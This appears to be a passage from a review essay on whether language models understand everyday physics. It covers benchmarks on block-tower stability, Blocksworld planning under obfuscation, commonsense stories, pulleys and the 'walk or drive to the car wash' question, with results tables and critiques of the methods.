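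Later models did somewhat better on a harder test. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 888 scenes from ShapeStacks, a collection of computer-generated piles of two to six objects, including cubes and cylinders. The models were given images of each pile from several angles and had to predict whether it would stay up.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
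| InternVL3-78B, the best open model | 57.5% |
| o4-mini | 59.3% |
| o3 | 64.1% |
| Human experts | 77.9% |

None of the nine open models reached 60%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, still scored well below the experts.

### Seeing or reasoning

A model could misjudge a tower because it misidentifies how the blocks line up, or because it lacks a concept of what makes a tower fall. Only the second cause would be evidence against a conceptual model of the world. A person with poor eyesight might do badly on ShapeStacks and still understand balance.

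Han and colleagues looked for the cause by reading the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They found errors of both kinds:

- **Seeing:** the models rarely got the number, colour or rough position of the objects wrong, but often missed small misalignments between layers.
- **Physics:** some models estimated the centre of mass of a cylinder lying on its side as if it were upright.
- **Drawing conclusions:** some models argued that a pile must be stable because nothing had moved, although the prompt explained that the pictures showed a single moment.

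The researchers consider perception errors the most serious, because a wrong description of the pile undermines all the reasoning that follows. Small misalignments can also determine whether the pile meets the centre-of-mass condition.

Poor vision does not explain all of the errors. The models tended to call taller piles unstable, so Han and colleagues took towers of two cubes and repeated them vertically to make towers of four and six, keeping the same horizontal offsets. This hardly changes the physics, since the taller towers also stand if the original upper cube's centre is over the lower cube. Yet most models became more likely to answer "unstable" as the towers grew. On a scale where positive scores favour "stable" and negative scores favour "unstable", InternVL3-14B's score fell from 0.99 for two cubes to 0.62 for four and −0.35 for six.

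These models apparently used the rule of thumb that tall piles fall. The rule is reasonable for most piles, and people may use it too. It would also help a system that could not see the offsets clearly, so the height bias could still result partly from poor vision.

Newer models do much better when they get the right views. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated rooms and includes a task on stacking and stability. It compares how a model does when it gets one view of a scene, explores the scene itself, or receives a series of views that the researchers selected as ideal.

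| | One view | Own exploration | Ideal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 62.9% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 78.7% | 84.3% |
| People | 36.0% | 84.3% | 86.5% |

The models did about as well as people with ideal views, and both did equally badly with one view. If GPT-5 had no usable knowledge of stability, better pictures should not have helped it this much. But actions in ESI-Bench include handling objects as well as moving around the room, so some of the ideal views may show what happened to a pile after a change. In those cases, GPT-5 could have seen the answer instead of predicting it.

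There is also evidence that a model can take in the relevant information and fail to use it. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on simple pictures of towers in which only the top block was out of line. Probes trained on the model's internal activity could tell stable towers from unstable ones much better than the model's answers did.

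The probe results are weaker evidence of physical understanding than they may appear. When only one block is out of line, a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to show whether the tower is stable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes information that a simple function could read directly from the input. The probes therefore show that the model kept the information, but not that it represented one block as supporting another.

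### Whether training teaches balance

If models need only a little practice to connect what they see with what they know about balance, training on one kind of tower should help with others. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than 13,000 ShapeStacks scenes, which raised its score on new scenes from 52.2% to 77.1%, close to the human experts' score. Its score rose less on two-dimensional towers, from 51.0% to 65.8%, and hardly changed on a test of support in scenes with moving objects, from 50.4% to 50.9%.

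The 2026 study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found even narrower learning. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to state how far to move a tower's top block sideways to centre it, and the model scored almost 20 out of 20. When they asked it to centre a block lying on the floor next to the tower, it scored slightly below zero, which is possible because wrong answers lost points. The calculation is the same in both tasks, except that the distances are larger in the second.

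Psychologists have suggested that children learn physics by handling things, so the researchers also compared two ways of training. One group of models learned from examples of correct moves. The other learned by trial and error in a simulator, which rewarded each move according to how stable the resulting tower was. Both groups learned their own tasks well, but neither reliably transferred what it had learned to other tasks. The models were fairly small, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Still, a model that had learned a general principle of balance should have been able to apply it to a block on the floor.

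Videos provide more information than pictures, since a tower may wobble before it falls. In *ViSTR-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 117 videos of Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. They cut each video before the outcome was visible and asked whether the tower would remain stable.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% |
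| Always giving the more common answer | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |

The best model gave only three more correct answers than a program that always gave the more common answer. GPT-5.4 received only 16 still frames from each video and may have missed an important movement, but Gemini 3.1 Pro received the full video and still scored no higher than the 43.6% it got from the question alone. Written instructions that broke the task into steps raised Gemini's score to 58.1%, which was still below the program's score.

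The Jenga test, unlike ESI-Bench, required models to predict an outcome they could not see, and people found this easy. Its results are the clearest evidence that models of early 2026 were poor at judging real piles, but they do not show whether the models failed to notice a slight lean or failed to understand what a lean implies. Questions asked in words avoid the first possibility, since they do not require vision.

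### The rules of Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. It contains some blocks, a table with room for all of them, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The planner must find a series of actions that leads from the starting arrangement to a goal. The hand can perform four actions, each only when certain conditions are met.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
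|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X and nothing is on Y | X is on Y and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X and nothing is on Y |

Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The shortest solution has four steps.

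| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A is on B; B and C are on the table; the hand is empty |
| 1 | Unstack A from B | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table |
| 2 | Put down A | A, B and C are on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A and C are on the table; the hand is empty |

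No shorter plan exists, because moving B onto C takes two actions, and the hand must first remove A and let go of it, which takes two more. Stacking A on C would also free the hand, but it would cover C. A planner that doesn't account for this will produce a plan that sounds sensible but breaks the rules at the final step.

### The same puzzle in meaningless words

Researchers use obfuscated problems to test whether a language model is working from the rules or from familiar words. They replace the names of the blocks, relations and actions with unrelated words or random strings, and keep everything else the same. The table shows one way to obfuscate the problem above.

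| | Ordinary version | Obfuscated version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A is on B. B is on the table. C is on the table. Nothing is on A. Nothing is on C. The hand is empty. | vorl jov kiv. plen kiv. plen zul. dosk jov. dosk zul. mibu. |
| Goal | B is on C. | vorl kiv zul. |
| Preconditions of one action | To unstack X from Y, X must be on Y, nothing may be on X, and the hand must be empty. | wexil X Y requires vorl X Y, dosk X and mibu. |
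| Plan | Unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C | wexil jov kiv, norb jov, trel kiv, grisp kiv zul |

The obfuscated version includes all the rules, so it contains everything needed to solve the problem. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, solves both versions equally easily because it never uses the meanings of the names. If a language model solves only the ordinary version, it must be relying on the words. It might be drawing on similar puzzles in its training data, or on ordinary texts in which people remove the top block first.

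Kambhampati and other critics take such failures as evidence that the models retrieve plans from memory rather than reason. But a person who understands blocks would also find the ordinary version easier, because knowing what blocks are would help, and would probably make mistakes with "vorl" and "dosk". Failing only the obfuscated version is therefore good evidence that a model can't reliably work from unfamiliar rules, but it is not evidence that the model has no concept of a block.

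### From early failures to rivals of classical planners

Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested early language models on Blocksworld and summed up their findings in the title of a 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Models still failed when they wrote out their reasoning or criticised their own plans, according to the summary in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026). The Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench, a collection that Valmeekam and colleagues developed, are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Some early models solved none of the obfuscated problems.

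Later models have improved greatly, as a much harder test shows. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 45 new problems for each of eight puzzles, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules, the problem, two worked examples from other puzzles and a list of common mistakes, and could not use other software. A separate program checked every step of each plan, and a single illegal action made the whole plan fail.

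The table shows how many problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu and LAMA are classical planners, and their results are the same for both versions.

| | Blocksworld, ordinary (of 45) | Blocksworld, obfuscated (of 45) | All puzzles, ordinary (of 360) | All puzzles, obfuscated (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
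| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 fits the critics' description, since it solved a few ordinary problems and no obfuscated ones. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, solved many of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, but obfuscation cut its successes from 19 to 3. GPT-5 lost fewer than half of its successes. Changing the words had only a small effect on the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more obfuscated Blocksworld problems than either classical planner. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more obfuscated problems than ordinary ones, though the difference may be due to chance.

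Corrêa and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5's improvement to training for problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a few failures may have come from running out of tokens.

The new problems rule out memorised answers, but a model could still remember how to solve Blocksworld problems in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles behind the random names. In Blocksworld it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works but can take many unnecessary steps, because it takes apart towers that were already correct. The test accepted any valid plan, and classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest one.

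Recognising the puzzle does not seem to explain the model's success, though. Obfuscation reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 on the four puzzles it recognised, and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised. It therefore handled obfuscation about as well when it had to treat the puzzle as new. A model must also compare the structure of the rules to recognise Blocksworld in a list of random strings, since no familiar words remain.

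The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which often took only seconds on a single processor. This difference matters when choosing a planning program, but it is irrelevant to whether the models can plan.

### How much the wording matters

Debnath and colleagues gave an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the names of relations and actions with meaningless ones. They reused the problems because comparing different sets can be misleading if one is harder. Each problem's shortest solution stayed the same length, at most ten steps.

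| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model went from 27 correct plans out of 40 to 16, and only the wording could have caused the drop. With so few problems, the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall decline is probably real. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or against the rules at that point.

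Some of these errors may have had little to do with planning, because the checking program rejected any plan that contained an action name missing from the renamed rules. A model that found the right sequence of actions but wrote "stack" instead of the new name would have failed. Even so, Qwen 2.5-72B evidently could not use the rules as well when the names were unfamiliar. Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to doing equally well with both sets of names, so dependence on familiar words is a weakness of particular models rather than a limit of language models in general.

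### What the rules leave out

To produce a valid plan with several hundred steps, a model has to track how the situation changes. Each action must be legal in the arrangement left by all the earlier ones, so forgetting one block can ruin the plan. Marcus complained that ChatGPT explained how a chess queen moves and then broke the rule during a game. By contrast, newer models often follow rules for hundreds of steps, even when the rules are unfamiliar. They may do this partly by writing the situation down in their reasoning, as a person might use pencil and paper. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether a model also tracks such a situation in its internal activity, using probes for the positions of pieces on game boards.

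However, the prompt supplies the whole model of the world that the planner needs. A conceptual world model is supposed to contain knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply, such as the fact that a block falls if its centre of mass is past the edge of its support. Blocks in Blocksworld have no weight, size or centre of mass, so a column of 477 is as stable as a column of two. Small misalignments would topple a real column that tall long before it was finished.

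Solving a Blocksworld problem is different from predicting how real blocks will behave. This is especially clear in the obfuscated version, which a model can solve without identifying it as a problem about blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed specialised planners in Blocksworld but could not predict whether a real Jenga tower would stand.

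## Questions about everyday physical situations

When a model answers a written question about an everyday situation, it has no picture to misread, as it might when judging a Jenga tower. But while a Blocksworld puzzle includes all the rules that a planner needs, an everyday question leaves out facts that the model has to supply, such as that a table wider than a doorway may still fit through on its side.

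### Stories for GPT-3 to finish

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests in which GPT-3 continued the opening of a short story. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. The tests used about 80 different openings, and GPT-3 continued most of them twice, once with its most probable text and once with some randomness.

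In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the hosts of a dinner party have to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3 had them remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. A table saw is built into a workbench, so it can't cut a door that is still standing, and removing the top half would not widen the doorway. In a third example, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Tokyo.

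The last two failures depended on the sampling method. GPT-3 sensibly had the hosts take the table apart when the sampling included some randomness, and it placed the birth in Barcelona when it generated its most probable text.

Marcus and Davis wrote the story openings to be difficult. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game continued sensibly. Among the remaining tests they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations, but they called these numbers "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 could fail at such stories, but not how often it would. In their magazine article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they blamed the small number of examples on OpenAI's refusal to give them research access to GPT-3.

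Some of the failures are also open to interpretation. Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 seemed to mistake grape juice for a poison. But a story about a poisoning might begin with a careless mix-up, a blocked nose and a drink that "looks OK", so a bad ending was a likely continuation even if the drink was harmless. Marcus and Davis also counted it as a failure when a diner without a spoon asked a neighbour to share one, but that is a mistake about manners rather than about the physical situation.

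### Later models and the same prompts

In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave six of the failed openings to a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran 80 examples and graded the answers strictly.

| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
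| GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2022 version answered that the table could be turned sideways, and that the juice would not taste great but would probably be fine. It rarely gave bizarre answers or wandered off the subject, but it got some questions wrong that the 2020 version had got right. When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, the 2020 version correctly counted seven frogs, while the 2022 version counted five.

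Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Chance could also look like improvement. If a model continues a story sensibly half the time, it will succeed on about three of six past failures when retested, even if it hasn't changed.

In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted, some of which Marcus had first used on GPT-2. Chance is a much less likely explanation here. A reader suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on these famous examples. Another pointed out that the web pages discussing them contained GPT-3's bad continuations, not good ones, so training on those pages alone might not have helped. GPT-4 reportedly did just as well on a couple of reworded versions, but these are too few to show whether the first reader was right. Marcus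 and Alexander drew opposite conclusions from these retests.

### Larger tests

PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, has thousands of questions that offer two ways to reach a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. People chose the better way about 95% of the time and the best model about 77%. GPT-3 soon reached 83%. PROST, a 2021 test by Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, has 18,736 questions about properties such as whether things roll, bounce or break. The models gave different answers depending on the order of the options, and struggled when the researchers changed "most" to "least" in a question. Both tests have been online for so long that a high score today would be weak evidence of understanding.

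Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test that a model can't pass by preferring the more common sentence. Each of its 4,374 items has two situations, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and two conclusions, *T*₁ and *T*₂. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left (*C*₁) or right (*C*₂), so the piano is now on Ali's right (*T*₁) or left (*T*₂). For full marks, a model has to satisfy both conditions:

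*p*(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > *p*(*T*₁ | *C*₂)

*p*(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > *p*(*T*₂ | *C*₁)

A model that satisfies one condition gets half marks, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

| | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions, the easiest of 11 domains | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Spatial relations, the hardest domain | 62% | 75% | 96% |
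| All domains | – | 80% | 95% |

The second-hardest domain for the models was physical relations, such as which of two objects is bigger. Swapping the names and objects in the items changed some models' scores by up to seven points, although it should make almost no difference to anyone who understands the situations. The models also tended to do well where a simple program that only compared words did well, a pattern that people did not show. Word associations therefore seem to have influenced the models' answers.

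People made some mistakes too. Many accepted that a bakery north of someone is to the south once that person turns around, though they presumably knew what "north" means. Ivanova and colleagues found that models usually did worse when asked directly than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned, so the models' direct answers understated the information they had. Nobody seems to have published EWoK scores for the strongest models of 2026.

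SimpleBench, a 2024 benchmark, has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with misleading details. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%.

Newer models can also control a simulated humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A failed attempt might come from a wrong prediction about an object or from clumsy control of the robot, so the score doesn't measure physical knowledge alone. Still, a model with no usable information about how things move would probably fail most attempts.

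### Counting pulleys

Psychologists have used pulleys to study how people imagine a machine in motion, because what a pulley system does depends on how its parts are connected. Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted this method for language models in *LLM world models are mental*. They asked the models about mechanical advantage, which is the distance someone pulls the rope divided by the distance the load rises. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls with half the force over twice the distance.

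The models received each diagram as computer code that gave the position of every rope and pulley. In the first experiment, they had to estimate the mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The researchers added pulleys that only changed the rope's direction, so that counting pulleys would not give the exact answer. In the other two experiments, the models had to choose between a working system and a useless one with the same number of parts.

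| Task | Guessing | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the exact mechanical advantage | 20% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Choose between a working system and randomly placed parts | 50% | 92.0% | 71.3% |
| Choose between a working system and one that is connected but can't lift the weight | 50% | 46.3% | 55.3% |

The models' estimates rose with the number of pulleys and did not depend on the height of the ceiling or the thickness of the rope. Counting pulleys is a sensible rule of thumb, since systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. But it didn't help in the last experiment, where both systems had the same number of pulleys and looked plausible. GPT-4o's score of 55.3% was slightly better than guessing, but it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right.

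The models' explanations were also unreliable. An early version of GPT-4 correctly picked a working pulley system over a jumble, but its explanation was that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

Robertson and Wolff think the language models may use an internal model of the pulleys that is too crude to represent how force reaches the weight. But a few rules of thumb, such as counting pulleys and checking whether the parts are near each other, would produce much the same results. The study did not test people on the code, and anyone would find it hard to trace a rope through a list of coordinates. It also tested only models from 2023 and 2024.

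### Should I walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich (2026) put the question to many more models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the software company Opper's blog. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

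| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The usual reasons for walking were that the distance was short and that walking saves fuel. On the first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered that one should drive, but it gave a bad reason, that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that one should walk. General ability doesn't explain the ranking well, since the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

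The company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question to find out whether they would do better, and 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, so Wunderlich concludes that it was about as reliable as the average person.

That comparison is doubtful. The participants had two buttons and little reason to think, and the post doesn't mention any check that they were paying attention. If 57% had pressed a button at random and everyone else had answered correctly, the result would also have been 71.5%. Each person answered only once, so the figure shows how the group split rather than how reliable any one person is. Unlike the people, the models also had to give a reason.

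More than a quarter of the control group's participants chose to walk, and hardly any of them can have believed that a car wash will clean a car that is parked at home. A person can therefore have all the relevant concepts and still give a quick wrong answer to this question. Careless clicking doesn't explain the 33 models that were wrong every time, because it would produce some right answers.

### How distance affects the answer

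Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models favour each answer, without relying on sampled text. They gave seven open models a version of the question in which the car wash was 100 metres away, added the word "Final:", and calculated the probabilities of the two possible next words. The score is

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about 9 times as likely, because *e*^2.2 ≈ 9. At −2.4, "drive" is about 11 times as likely.

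Six of the models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six, with an average of −2.4. The researchers also asked about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across the three situations, the first six models together got 9 of 108 questions right, while GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

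Li and colleagues then repeated the question with 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if it is close and driving if it is far. If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, and the score should stay below zero throughout. If the model treats it as just one consideration among others, the car wash scores should follow the coffee shop scores but be lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

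*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) + δ

The second pattern appeared in all seven models, and the table shows five of them. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they had exactly the same shape.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average difference (δ) | Drives to coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
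| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, still favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. That shift was no larger than in most of the models that failed.

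All seven models favoured driving more for the car wash than for coffee. In Qwen3-32B, the average difference was −2.9, which means the odds of driving over walking were about 18 times as high for the car wash as for coffee. This preference might reflect knowledge that the car has to come along, but it might also reflect a simple association, since texts about car washes mention driving more often than texts about coffee do.

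Removing or changing the distance had a larger effect than changing the purpose of the trip. Li and colleagues replaced the distance with a blank, with the vague phrase "not far from my home", or with 100 kilometres, and each change moved every model towards driving. When they replaced the purpose instead, for example with buying a coffee, the effects were smaller and went in both directions. In the six models that failed, the distance had about 9 to 38 times as much influence as the purpose when the replacement phrases had the opposite meaning, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when they were vague. They therefore treat this ratio as a rough indication and rely on the comparison with coffee.

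A model that favours walking, shown by a score above zero, gives stronger evidence against understanding than one whose score merely changes with distance. Someone who knows that the car has to be at the destination might still be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, because at 10 kilometres the distance is also a reason to drive. The results also depend heavily on the method of asking. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in every wording here, but chose it only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test.

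### The same question without the constraint

"Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but a model could give it without considering where the car is, just because driving seems the safer recommendation. Li and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single fact. In one pair, someone wants to take home either a couch or a lamp. Only the couch requires a vehicle, so a model that understands the situation should answer the two questions differently.

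The researchers kept 100 pairs for which at least four of five human raters agreed on the better option in both versions. They tested ten models in July 2026, and the table shows seven of them. The middle column covers the 16 pairs in which something has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question.

| | Right when the constraint applies | Right when something has to be at the destination | Wrongly applies the constraint when it is absent |
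|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | – | 9.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 18% of cases it recommended something unnecessary, like hiring a van to move a lamp. It would have had a perfect score on a test without the second version of each question. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its answers between versions as consistently as the human raters did, and the raters had an advantage because the researchers had used their agreement to decide which pairs to keep.

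The best models of mid-2026 therefore seem to have overcome the weakness that the car wash question exposed, while GPT-5.4 still had it. The developers have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no comparable tests of them. The original question is no longer a very useful test because so many people have discussed it online.

### Stating the goal first

Researchers have also tried to correct the answer by changing the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each one 20 times. Some included the STAR method, a job interview technique in which the speaker describes a situation, task, action and result, in that order.

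| Added to the question | Answered "drive" first time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| The role, plus the STAR method | 85% |
| The role, the STAR method and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

The facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, helped much less than the STAR method, which contained no information about cars. In all 17 successful answers with the role and the STAR method, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, or something similar. In the three failures, it described the task as mainly about the person. Once the model had written that the car had to get to the car wash, "drive" was the natural continuation.

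The errors mostly disappeared without any new information about the world, as one would expect if the model already had knowledge that the test didn't reveal. But Jo didn't ask a matching question in which walking was right, such as one about buying a gift card at the car wash, so the STAR method might just have made the model recommend driving more often.

The improvement also depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly all 100 times with the short STAR prompt. When STAR was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching program, the model answered correctly 0% of the time with one user profile and 30% with another.

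Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one case the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. But the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers under 60 words, so answering first may not be the only cause. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the STAR method, so it is unclear how much the method helped that model.

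Li and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tried similar prompts on four models and scored both versions of each question. Asking the models to break the goal into steps improved DeepSeek R1's score slightly but reliably and didn't improve the others'. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on questions like the car wash one, but no prompt raised its score by more than half a point when the constraint applied. Asking it to list the necessary conditions made it about five points more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there.

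These results don't necessarily contradict Jo's. The test required the model to put its choice on the first line, so any steps it wrote out came after the answer, as in the interview-coaching program. Prompting the model to show its steps could not fix this problem, though a model that reasons privately before it writes could avoid it.

### Noticing a problem and going along with it

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether prominent details distract models from noticing that a plan is impossible, a tendency they call salience bias. They asked models for calculations or schedules in 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not carry out the task.

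Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models passed less than 30% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that worked best. Marcus and Davis had selected their stories in a similar way.

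Models often noticed the problem and did the task anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44.0% of cases and pointed out the problem and stopped in 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often state it. The researchers conclude that salient details suppress knowledge that models already have.

This conclusion is well supported when the model had mentioned the problem in its first answer. The support is weaker when the model carried out the whole task without objecting, which happened in 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek R1's. A model might also treat a request to calculate something as an exercise, as a pupil does when asked how long a bath takes to fill with the plug out.

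### Whether the model misunderstood the question

The car wash question is odd because people usually ask whether to walk or drive only when both are possible, and mention a distance only when it matters. A cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the person only wants to ask about prices. On this view, "walk" is a reasonable answer to what someone would normally mean by the question. The raters in *The Model Says Walk* may have had similar trouble, because the rejected scenarios apparently include a version of this question.

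The models' reasons don't fit this defence well. A model that had assumed the car was already at the car wash would probably have mentioned it, but the models usually cited the short distance and saving fuel. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, without explaining how the car would get there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

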